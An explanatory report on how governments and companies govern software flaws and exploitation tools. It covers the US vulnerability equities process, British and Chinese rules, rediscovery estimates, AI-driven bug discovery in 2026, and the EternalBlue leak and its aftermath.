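# Governing Dual-Use Hacking Tools and AI Models with Offensive Cyber Abilities

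## What are offensive cyber tools, and why do defenders need them too?

Offensive cyber tools are programs and techniques for getting into a computer, or taking control of it, by a route its owner did not mean to leave open. Intelligence agencies use them to spy, and criminals use them to steal and extort. Security staff use the same tools on their own systems to find weaknesses before someone else does. Governments, companies and researchers have all made rules about who may keep, use, sell or publish such tools, and in 2025 and 2026 they had to work out how those rules apply to general-purpose AI models that can do some of the same work. Many of the field's disputes arise because a rule that keeps a tool from attackers is likely to keep it from defenders too.

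### The parts of a tool

Most tools start from a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from the Carnegie Mellon University centre that helps researchers and manufacturers deal with flaws, defines the term more broadly to include poor configuration and unexpected interactions between systems. An exploit is code or a procedure that someone creates to gain access or control through a flaw. The product's maker can respond with a patch, a correction that removes the flaw only from machines whose owners install it.

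Attackers often need more than one flaw, because phones and web browsers have several layers of protection and an attacker may have to get through each in turn. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of such attacks, reports several "chains" from 2025 that joined three or more flaws to reach a single goal.

Even a good exploit chain mostly just provides access to a machine. Its user also needs software to run there and a way to send that software commands. An exploitation toolkit packages exploits for reuse, along with the software to deliver them and control the machines reached. The Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021), from a Washington think tank, uses a broader definition that divides an offensive capability into five "pillars": finding flaws and writing exploits, developing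 the malicious software they deliver, technical command and control, managing operations, and training and support. The last two depend mostly on people, so a government that buys an exploit but has nobody able to run an operation can do little with it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the product's maker does not yet know about it. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to work on a fix, but usage varies. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit and a zero-day attack, which differ over whose knowledge counts and whether a fix has to exist. Google's reviewers count any flaw that attackers used before a patch was public, even if the maker knew about it and was working on a fix. By that definition there were 90 in 2025, excluding those nobody has detected.

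### The life of one flaw

Suppose a company called Tarn sells a device that hospital and council staff use to log in when they work from home. A programmer leaves a check out of one update, so the device starts accepting certain commands from people who have not logged in, and nobody notices for three years.

Rules can already apply when a freelance researcher studies a product, because laws on computer misuse and copyright may limit what the researcher can do to it. Herr (2017), in *Countering the Proliferation of Malware*, proposed changing two such US statutes, arguing that they deter honest researchers.

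The researcher can tell Tarn privately and publish only after a fix or a deadline. This is called coordinated disclosure, and its rules cover how long Tarn gets to fix the flaw and what the researcher may publish. Alternatively, the researcher can sell the finding to a broker, who might resell it to an agency abroad. The resale may need an export licence, and the agency may then have to put the flaw through an equities process, its government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it for its own use.

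Suppose the researcher sells the flaw and the agency keeps it. The agency's engineers then write an exploit, which usually takes weeks. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, puts the median at 22 days. Rules at this stage cover who may have the exploit, how they must store it and which operations may use it.

The agency may be able to keep the flaw secret for a long time. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 flaws and found an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter stayed secret for less than 18 months and another quarter for a decade or more, and a flaw's severity did not predict how long it stayed secret. These numbers are nearly ten years old and describe flaws that somebody had found and kept private, so they may not apply to flaws in general.

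The agency also can't know that it is the only one aware of the vulnerability. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* says, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." An Atlantic Council analysis concluded that governments can almost never be sure a capability is unique to them. When someone else finds the same vulnerability, it is called rediscovery. In Tarn's case, this happens two years later, when a student finds the missing check and reports it. Tarn confirms the report, ranks it against other reports, then writes and tests a patch. It publishes the patch with a notice and a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. A rule could set a deadline for these steps or require Tarn to tell the authorities.

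Publishing the patch helps the hospitals, but it also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Tarn's customers remain exposed until they install it, and they are slow to do so because a hospital cannot restart its gateway in the middle of a shift and a hurried patch can break something else. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) makes the general point that an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to cover every system, and that installing patches takes coordination and care that are hard to speed up.

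Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) looked at flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack, which one would expect owners to fix first. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Some machines never get the patch, because the maker has dropped the product or gone out of business, or because the owner has decided that changing the machine is the greater risk, as can happen in a safety-critical plant. A rule could require owners to patch by a certain date, but Herr preferred that companies publicly disclose how long they take.

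Criminals arrive last in Tarn's story, with their own exploit and a list of gateways that still lack the patch. The ordinary criminal law on breaking into computers applies to them. Real attacks don't always follow this order. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 episode involving SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in which at least two groups attacked before the patch came out and three more attacked afterwards. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a yearly report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, finds that the first attack now comes an average of seven days before the patch, whereas in 2018 it came 63 days after. That average covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and a few that attackers used in secret for months could pull it down a long way. Patching still helps, since the SharePoint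 customers who patched promptly shut out the three later groups.

### Why defenders work with attack tools

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, made to find its weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Under the CHECK scheme, the NCSC approves private companies to test government systems and critical infrastructure. Part of the British state's security therefore depends on companies that keep attack tools.

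Testers need to do more than hand over a list of suspected flaws, mainly because such lists are long and most of the entries never lead to harm. The security company Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, a rate of about 0.8%. Owners also have more urgent work than they can finish. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* cites Verizon data showing that the median organisation had 16 flaws from the US list to deal with in 2025, up from 11. Administrators therefore want to know which flaws would let an intruder into their own network. A flaw may sit behind another barrier that holds, or behind one that everybody wrongly believed would hold, and running an exploit is the most direct way to find out.

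Incident responders, the people a victim calls after a break-in, need to read attack code to learn what the intruder could reach and how to recognise the same code on other machines. Herr describes researchers passing samples of malicious software across time zones so that analysis can continue around the clock. Product makers also need working exploits to confirm that a reported vulnerability is real and, later, to test whether the patch fixes it.

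Herr's main example of the overlap is Metasploit, a free collection of penetration-testing tools that Rapid7 maintains. An attacker can use its software to break into a machine, and the machine's owner would run the same software to protect it. The difference is whether the owner has given permission. According to *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, testers typically work "under specific constraints", but those constraints are set in a contract and don't change the code. Herr concluded that it is very hard to tell from a program, before anyone uses it, what its holder intends.

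### Three senses of "dual-use"

Offensive cyber tools are usually called dual-use, meaning that they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, in this case defence and attack. The term comes from arms control, where, as *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* explains, it referred to civilian technologies that could also serve military purposes. The civilian-military distinction fits hacking tools poorly, because armies defend networks and many thieves are civilians. Another problem is that people apply the term to objects, knowledge and skills, and a rule that suits one of these may do nothing about the others.

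Cobalt Strike is a commercial package for penetration testers, but intruders have used it so widely that its main component, Beacon, was the malware Mandiant encountered most often for five years. According to Help Net Security, Beacon appeared in more than a quarter of investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025. Whatever caused the decline, the harm a dual-use program does can evidently change over time. *Dual-use decision making*, an article on research ethics, likewise treats dual-use potential as a matter of degree. When a tool has a seller, a state can license its sale.

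Knowledge is harder to control. Tarn can use a sentence describing the check its programmer forgot, but so can an attacker, and nobody can retract that sentence once it is public. Biologists faced this problem earlier. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* traces how concern moved from technologies and materials to research itself, using an influential 2004 US report as its example.

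UK Government Security's *Penetration testing*, which describes the skill for government staff, includes judging whether a flaw is exploitable and running exploits where appropriate. Someone with this skill can use it for another employer without copying a file or carrying anything a customs officer could find.

### Who holds the tools, and what rules can govern

States hold many of the most capable tools. Intelligence agencies use them to collect secrets, militaries to disrupt an enemy's systems, and police to get into suspects' devices. The Atlantic Council has observed that tools and skills useful against terrorism and crime can also be used to spy on journalists or business rivals, so even those who hold the tools lawfully may misuse them.

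A private trade supplies states with offensive cyber tools. Contractors build tools to order, and brokers resell flaws they buy from the people who find them. Other companies sell ready-made access to a target's data. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a report on this business, their customers are mostly states that could not develop the means themselves. In 2025, for the first time since Google began counting, it attributed more of the zero-days used in attacks to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Because the customers are mostly states, this does not mean that states are losing ground to business.

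Penetration testers and independent researchers hold offensive tools for defence, for sale or out of curiosity, while criminals hold them to make money. Google linked nine zero-days in 2025 to financially motivated groups. That is few relative to the volume of crime, partly because slow patching means criminals can usually exploit flaws that are already public. These categories overlap. CERT/CC's *Terms and Definitions* points out that a single company making tools for testers may also find flaws, report them, coordinate the response and publish exploits.

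AI developers are the newest holders of offensive cyber tools. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Amazon and Microsoft, a model that can find and exploit flaws, so that they could use it for defensive work (United States Cybersecurity Magazine, 2026).

Rules can govern four things that any of these holders might do. Holding means having the tool, as the agency does while it keeps Tarn's flaw in its store. Using means running the tool against a system, with or without the owner's permission. Transferring means passing it to a chosen recipient, by sale, gift or loan. Disclosing means telling the maker or the public about a flaw, normally so that someone will fix it. These categories sometimes overlap. For example, a researcher who posts a working exploit online discloses a flaw and also transfers a tool to everyone who reads the page.

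A person can use an AI model without holding a copy of it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and its weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Most customers use such a model through its developer's service, which runs on the developer's computers and lets the developer refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. Some developers keep their models' weights private, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Anyone who has the weights can give copies to others and, with enough computing power, run the model without going through the developer.

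## How does a government decide whether to keep a software flaw secret?

The agency that bought the flaw in Tarn's gateway must decide whether to tell Tarn. If it does, the hospitals get a patch, but the agency loses its way into every other network that uses the device, including those of hostile states. Staying quiet preserves that access but leaves the hospitals exposed to anyone else who notices the missing check. A few governments have published a procedure for making this decision. The best documented is the American Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake.

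### The American procedure

The US government has had a written process since 2010. It kept the text secret until a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, forced it to release a redacted copy, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015). In November 2017 the White House published a new charter. In *Document*, a post on the legal site Lawfare, Sauter (2017) described it as a policy on when officials will tell companies about flaws and when they will withhold them for intelligence purposes.

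The charter presumes that the government will disclose a flaw unless there is a demonstrable, overriding need to use it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. This presumption is executive branch policy and is not required by statute. *White House releases new VEP charter* (2017), a response from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, backed the PATCH Act, a bill that would have written a review process into law. Congress never passed it, so a president can rewrite or drop the charter.

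A flaw has to go through the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Under the charter, a flaw counts as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it or information about it is in the open. Tarn doesn't know about the flaw, so the agency has to submit it. The agency would not have to submit a customer's bad configuration, or a product that never had any security features.

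The submitting agency sends the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. The NSA is the process's executive secretariat and has one business day to notify the other members. Any agency with an interest then has five business days to agree or object. An objector must hold talks with the submitting agency within seven business days, and if they can't settle it, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

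The board meets monthly. Ten departments and offices have seats: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Several have more than one part represented. Defense, for example, includes Cyber Command and both the offensive and defensive sides of the NSA. The board seeks consensus and votes if it can't reach one. The result is preliminary because an agency that lost can appeal it through the National Security Council's ordinary committees.

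The NSA's position here has always attracted suspicion. As secretariat it circulates the papers, keeps the records and prepares the annual report, while its signals intelligence staff are among the people with most to lose from disclosure. It gets no casting vote for this work, and it also has a defensive mission that can pull the other way. Jason Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, recall that the agency's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the maker. The charter also routes flaws in cryptography that the NSA has certified or approved to the NSA itself, which then submits them. (AI companies' reports of cryptographic weaknesses to the agency in 2026 have given its double role a new importance.)

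Members weigh four groups of considerations. The first and longest group is defensive and covers how widely people use the product, how hard the flaw is to find and exploit, what damage an attacker could do, whether a patch is likely, and whether owners would install it. The second covers the flaw's value for operations and whether the agency has another way to get the same result. The last two cover how relations with industry and with other countries would be affected if it came out that the government knew about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to these considerations, so two boards could apply it in good faith to Tarn's gateway and reach opposite answers.

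The government also has options between fully disclosing a flaw and keeping it entirely secret. It can share advice on defending against attacks without describing the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, limit how its own agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker indirectly.

If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, the members review that decision every year until they disclose the flaw or it becomes public. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who led the rewrite, described a six-month window, but Mozilla noticed that the charter allows a year. Joyce also described a faster second review for especially sensitive flaws and those agencies disagreed on.

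### What escapes review

The charter exempts from review flaws that government researchers or incident responders find and intend to disclose quickly. This is sensible, since waiting a month for the board would only delay the patch. A classified annex contains further exceptions, so the public doesn't know what they are. Agencies must report their use of these exceptions to the coordinator, who can veto it.

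The most important published exception concerns agreements with third parties. A private company or foreign government may tell an agency about a flaw on condition that the agency keeps it secret, and under the charter such agreements can restrict what the government discloses. The 2010 policy had expressly included flaws that companies and allies disclosed to the government. The terms of a contract can also keep a flaw out of review. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to open an iPhone that had belonged to a gunman in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

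In Tarn's case, whether the board reviews the flaw depends largely on the broker's terms. The board sees the flaw if the agency bought it outright, but may have nothing to discuss if the agency bought only a working tool and promised confidentiality. A broker who wants to sell the same flaw to several governments has a strong reason to insist on that promise.

### Thirty-nine flaws

The latest published count is for fiscal year 2023, which ended that September. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process that year, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Of these, 29 were first submissions and 10 were reconsiderations of flaws that the government had not released in earlier years, so the periodic review does sometimes change the outcome.

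The public appendix reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many were submitted for review or how many agencies excluded from it. The classified version must give both numbers to Congress's intelligence committees, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day. Without those numbers, the 39 could be nearly everything the board looked at or a small part of it. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that percentage doesn't cover flaws outside the review, and the rest could include the most dangerous ones.

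Outsiders also don't know which products the 39 flaws affected, how severe they were or how long the government had held them. The appendix lists the number that makers later patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. This omission is strange, because the public benefits from disclosure almost entirely through the patch, and the charter tells agencies to notify the secretariat when a maker refuses to act or acts too slowly.

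### Britain, China and the others

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own equities process in 2018. It also defaults to disclosure and requires a review of retained flaws at least once a year, but it keeps more of the decision within the intelligence agencies. A technical panel from those agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw first. Cases it can't settle go to an Equity Board, which a senior NCSC official usually chairs and other departments join when needed. The NCSC's chief executive can send the hardest cases to the director of GCHQ and, if necessary, the foreign secretary.

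This means the defenders chair the British process, unlike the American one. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and the ministries responsible for trade and energy have no standing seat, unlike their American counterparts. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies, provides an outside check by examining how the process works. Britain also has a version of the third-party exception, under which GCHQ does not review a flaw that a partner has already reviewed and shared. If the United States decides to keep Tarn's flaw secret and shares it with Britain, the security of British hospitals may depend on an American decision.

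Unlike the American and British processes, which concern what the state must tell companies, China's 2021 regulation requires makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The regulation also forbids people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker, and restricts publication before a patch exists. Few serious flaws have a tested patch within two days, so the state will usually know about a flaw while customers are still exposed.

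The rule doesn't explicitly allow intelligence agencies to exploit the reports, and a government could want them purely for defence. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, traced the ministry's sharing arrangements to bodies that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to a rise in zero-day use by Chinese state hackers, though that inference rests mostly on timing. China has published no procedure for deciding when the state should refrain from using a reported flaw.

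The Chinese rule also complicates American disclosure. If Tarn sells its gateway in China and the rule covers it, a private warning from the US government could oblige Tarn to report the flaw to Chinese authorities within 48 hours. An American official who favours disclosure would then have to weigh the risk of giving a rival a head start in exploiting the flaw.

Canada's and Australia's signals intelligence agencies have published statements on how they decide whether to keep a flaw secret. Germany made responsible handling of zero-days a goal in its 2021 cybersecurity strategy but has not published a working process. In the Netherlands, a member of parliament drafted a bill to create one. Most states that run hacking operations have published nothing on the subject. None of the governments with a public process appears to have issued a revised text in 2025 or 2026, although pressure on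 the US government to do so has grown.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Much of the case for secrecy depends on how likely an adversary is to find the flaw too. If nobody else finds it and the agency's copy doesn't leak, keeping it secret does the hospitals no harm. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered.

Ablon and Bogart, at RAND, used the private records of a group that develops exploits to study 207 exploits from between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. The share was about 5.7% of the stock in a typical year, less than 1% over 90 days, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

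Herr and the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records instead. *Taking Stock* (2017) covers more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The researchers estimated that two or more people independently reported 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. In Android, about a fifth of the flaws had a second finder within 90 days.

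The two teams counted different events in different populations. RAND studied flaws that professionals had thought worth turning into exploits, and those professionals had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. *Taking Stock* studied flaws that people had reported in products that thousands search, often for a reward, so easy-to-find flaws are probably overrepresented in its sample. Duplicate discoveries also tend to occur close together, when several people examine the same new code with the same tools, so a first-year rate of 15% may not continue for seven years.

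RAND's method, by contrast, undercounts rediscoveries because it detects a second finder only when the flaw becomes public. If a Chinese agency found one of the 207 flaws and also kept it secret, RAND would still count the flaw as undiscovered by others, yet this is the case an equities board should worry about. The RAND sample is the closer match to a government's stockpile, but 5.7% is best read as a lower estimate.

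Small differences in the yearly rate of rediscovery add up over a long period of secrecy. If the chance of rediscovery is r every year, the chance that nobody finds the flaw in t years is (1 − r)^t, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − r)^t. The table applies this formula to 6.9 years, the average time that flaws in the RAND study stayed secret. Its last two rows use invented rates, not measured ones, to illustrate the effect of faster discovery.

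| Yearly rate of rediscovery | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 6.9 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% | 33% | 11.8 years |
| 15% (low end of *Taking Stock*) | 15% | 67% | 4.3 years |
| 30% (illustration) | 30% | 91% | 1.9 years |
| 50% (illustration) | 50% | 99% | 1 year |

At the lowest annual rediscovery rate, an agency that keeps a flaw for 6.9 years has a two-in-three chance of remaining the only finder. At 15%, that chance falls to one in three. At 50%, there is an even chance that someone else has found the flaw by the first annual review, and holding that review at six months would lower the chance to 29%.

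A rough calculation shows how the annual rediscovery rate, r, affects the decision. Suppose keeping the flaw is worth V a year to the agency, and the public would suffer harm H if a hostile party found it. Leaving everything else aside, secrecy is the better choice only while V is greater than r × H. At a rate of 5.7%, the harm must be about 17.5 times the yearly value before disclosure is better. At 15% it must be 6.7 times, and at 50% only twice. This calculation overstates the risk of secrecy because it treats everyone who rediscovers the flaw as hostile. If a student notices the missing check and tells Tarn, the agency loses its access but the hospitals are better off.

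### Keep some, or disclose nearly all?

Joyce defended keeping some flaws secret on the grounds that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Such flaws may be the only way to spy on a foreign intelligence service that patches promptly and encrypts its messages. Police make a related argument that if they can break into one suspect's phone through an existing flaw, they have less reason to demand that makers weaken the encryption on everyone's phones.

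People who favour disclosing nearly everything reply that suspects, foreign spies and hospitals all use the same software. A government can't leave a flaw open only on its enemies' machines. It also can't guarantee that the flaw will stay secret. EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, leaked in 2017 and was then used in other people's attacks. The people who bear the risk have no say in the decision and usually never learn of it.

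Supporters of retention answer that disclosure protects less than it appears to. Most intruders get in through flaws that are already public, so disclosing a few dozen zero-days a year would not stop most crime. Ablon and Bogart drew a similar lesson from the low rediscovery rate they found. If an adversary probably doesn't have a flaw, fixing it probably removes no threat. *Taking Stock* gives more support to disclosure. Combining its rates with an estimate of the NSA's stock, it suggests that flaws the US government had kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days that defenders catch in use each year. The size of that stock is a guess, so the result can't be much firmer.

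Another disagreement, which Schneier raised in *The Atlantic* in 2014, is over how many flaws a product contains. If serious flaws are scarce, each patch noticeably reduces the number attackers can use, but if they are plentiful, disclosure achieves little because an attacker who loses one soon finds another. Plentiful flaws also weaken the case for keeping any particular one secret, since the agency can find a replacement too. With so many flaws to find, two people searching separately will seldom find the same one, which would keep rediscovery low.

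Another objection is that disclosure would disarm Washington, which would be giving up its tools while Beijing collects new ones every 48 hours. This has some force against disclosing everything but less against disclosing a particular flaw, because a rival that is searching hard may already have it. The charter's own criteria probably offer a better way to decide about Tarn's gateway. Thousands of hospitals and councils use the device, it faces the internet, and the flaw requires no login. An agency would need a very good target to justify keeping this flaw secret. Secrecy would be much easier to justify for a flaw in an obscure radio that only one foreign navy uses.

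### Flaws that AI finds

Every part of this calculation changes if software can search for flaws cheaply and continuously. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, from October 2026, cites research by the security company VulnCheck in which the number of flaws discovered had doubled in a year, partly because of AI. That same week, companies and government agencies were rushing to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Someone had found them with an OpenAI model, and any agency that had been keeping either one secret could no longer do so.

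The best indication of how this could affect rediscovery comes from inside Microsoft. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of a May 2026 staff meeting about Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model that Microsoft was using to search its own code. The model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint in April alone. An engineer asked whether adversaries would have the same flaws a day after such a model became generally available, and colleagues agreed that they would. This is only an expectation, and nobody has yet published a measured rate to compare with the two from 2017. It is reasonable, though, because two teams running the same model over the same code are hardly searching independently.

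Some of the people Reuters interviewed were less alarmed. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, said that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are hard to use in an attack. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote *After the Flood* and was a White House cybersecurity coordinator under Barack Obama, says in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of flaws and that there is no sign of this share rising. But he says that a flaw that once took months to reach criminals' toolkits now takes hours or days, so an equities board that misjudges a flaw has less time to react.

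Volume is also a problem. The process released 39 flaws in a year, and it relies on a monthly board and a separate exchange of views on each disputed case, so it can't handle hundreds of findings a month from one product. If agencies run such models themselves, they will have to sort flaws into groups or leave most of them to a default rule. The charter already makes disclosure the default. The simplest reform would be to apply that default automatically to any flaw that a widely available model can find, while letting agencies ask for exceptions. The drawback is that officials would need to keep testing which flaws those models can find, because the answer would change with every release.

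Proposals to revise the process appeared through the summer and autumn of 2026. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) lists updates to the process among the reforms the company presented at a White House consultation in June, but does not explain what those updates should be. The company is more specific about how defenders rank flaws. It wants public records to show when an AI system has demonstrated that a flaw is exploitable, and when several minor flaws combine into a serious one. An equities board could use the same information, since it now has to judge a flaw's danger partly by how bad it looks in isolation.

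A paper excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that disclosure should become a coordinated national and international effort, with AI searching for flaws in both the United States and China. Healey and Daniel argued in September that the coming flood of flaws requires changes to how the US government retains them for offensive operations. Their argument carries some weight because Daniel, as White House coordinator in 2014, had publicly defended the government's right to keep some flaws.

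On 14 July 2026, the government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, alongside the older process. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that it is voluntary and that the Treasury set it up in consultation with several officials, including the director of the NSA. Its purpose is to get flaws patched, so reports to it seem to fall under the charter's exception for flaws that officials mean to disclose quickly. But Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that the government had said very little about how it would work. Companies that contribute will want to know whether an intelligence agency may use a reported flaw while the maker is still preparing a patch. Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in disclosure, also warned in the article that a single store of unpatched flaws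 is an obvious target for thieves.

The third-party exception may matter more here than it did for iPhones. The executive order behind Gold Eagle also directs agencies to negotiate access to the most capable models before their release. An agency that tests such a model on common software will probably find new flaws. If the access agreement limits what the agency may disclose about its tests, the board might not be able to review those flaws, so whoever drafts the agreements will also be setting equities policy.

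## Who is trusted with a state's exploitation tools, and what happens when they leak?

Suppose the equities board lets the agency keep the flaw in Tarn's gateway secret. The hospitals then depend on the agency, and on any company that supplied the exploit, to keep it from leaking.

### Building and guarding a toolkit

Agencies write some of their hacking tools themselves, as the NSA did in a large division long known as Tailored Access Operations, and buy others from contractors. The best documented contractor is Trenchant, mainly because its general manager turned out to be a thief. L3Harris, an American defence company, formed Trenchant in 2018 from two small Australian firms. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, former Australian intelligence officers helped start one of the firms, and the other made the tool that opened the San Bernardino gunman's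 iPhone for the FBI.

Brokers also supply agencies, and they are harder to find out about. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls brokers and resellers essential connectors in this trade and their opacity a gap in current policy. An agency that buys through a broker may not learn who found the flaw or who else has bought it. Even a supplier that sells under its own name can be hard to vet. In September 2026, the US Justice Department charged two leaders of Oxygen Forensics, a phone-hacking company, with hiding its Russian ownership to win millions of dollars in government contracts (Starks, *Phone-hacking company that won U.S. security agency contracts hid Russian ownership*, 2026). The allegation has not yet been tested in court.

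Governments publish little about how they store these tools, but the basic measures are the ones they use for other secrets. They investigate people before clearing them, limit each person to the material the job requires, and log who opens or copies a file. The most sensitive code usually sits on an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the internet. Trenchant had one, but the person who runs such a network can often see everything on it, including the logs.

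Separate rules govern who can approve a tool's use. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency needs a warrant to hack a device, which a minister must sign and, except in an emergency, a judge must approve in advance. American police need a warrant from a judge. For American military operations, a 2012 presidential directive sent many decisions to the White House, and a 2018 memorandum let the defence secretary make more of them. These rules restrain officials who seek approval, but they don't stop an employee from copying a tool onto a drive without asking.

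### Sharing the effect and keeping the tool

If a state gives a hacking tool to an ally, both have to guard it. NATO avoids this through a scheme called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies, or SCEPVA. A NATO commander asks for an effect, such as making an enemy's air-defence radar stop working for an hour, and any member state may agree or refuse. If one agrees, its own people choose the tool, plan the operation and carry it out. *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), from C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre that studies military command, explains that the state transfers no capabilities, forces or command authority to the commander.

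Almost all of NATO's cyber capabilities belong to its members' own services, according to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*. In 2018, the German general who ran NATO's new cyber operations centre said the alliance would not carry out offensive operations itself but would integrate cyber effects from willing members, Breaking Defense (2018) reported. In July 2026, NATO's governing council announced that it had strengthened its framework for integrating these effects, but Valente Rasquinho's (2026) account of the announcement, *NATO'dan Rusya'nın siber faaliyetlerine kınama*, gives no details.

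States have good reasons to prefer this to handing over the tool. JAPCC's *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, from a military centre that studies air power, points out that an adversary can copy a cyber weapon or take it apart to see how it works, and will eventually fix the flaw behind it. One careless operation by an ally could therefore cost the owner access it had spent years building. The ally would also learn which flaws the owner had been keeping from manufacturers, and some of those manufacturers might be the ally's own companies. (If Tarn has its headquarters there, that could be an awkward conversation.)

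Because of this secrecy, the commander knows little about the tool and can't easily judge whether an operation will work, or whether it is lawful and safe for civilians. Two allies may also be inside the same enemy network, each unaware that the other's operation could expose its own. Handing over the tool would let the recipient test it and plan around it.

The closest intelligence partners seem to accept more exposure, although the terms of their arrangements are secret. Trenchant sells to agencies in all of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). A single theft from a shared supplier can damage several countries at once, even if they don't give each other tools. The best-known joint project is Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. Reporters have attributed it to the United States and Israel. It escaped onto ordinary computers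 in 2010, and David Sanger of *The New York Times* later reported that American officials blamed a change the Israelis had made to the code.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in *The Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that officials had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft but had kept it secret. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools, and the following January it advertised a set that targeted Windows. According to the *Post*, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

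WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread by itself from 12 May. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's health trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British health department later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

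NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered through an update to Ukrainian tax software and destroyed data on every machine it could reach, in Ukraine and well beyond. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the White House estimated total damage at more than $10 billion. The US and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

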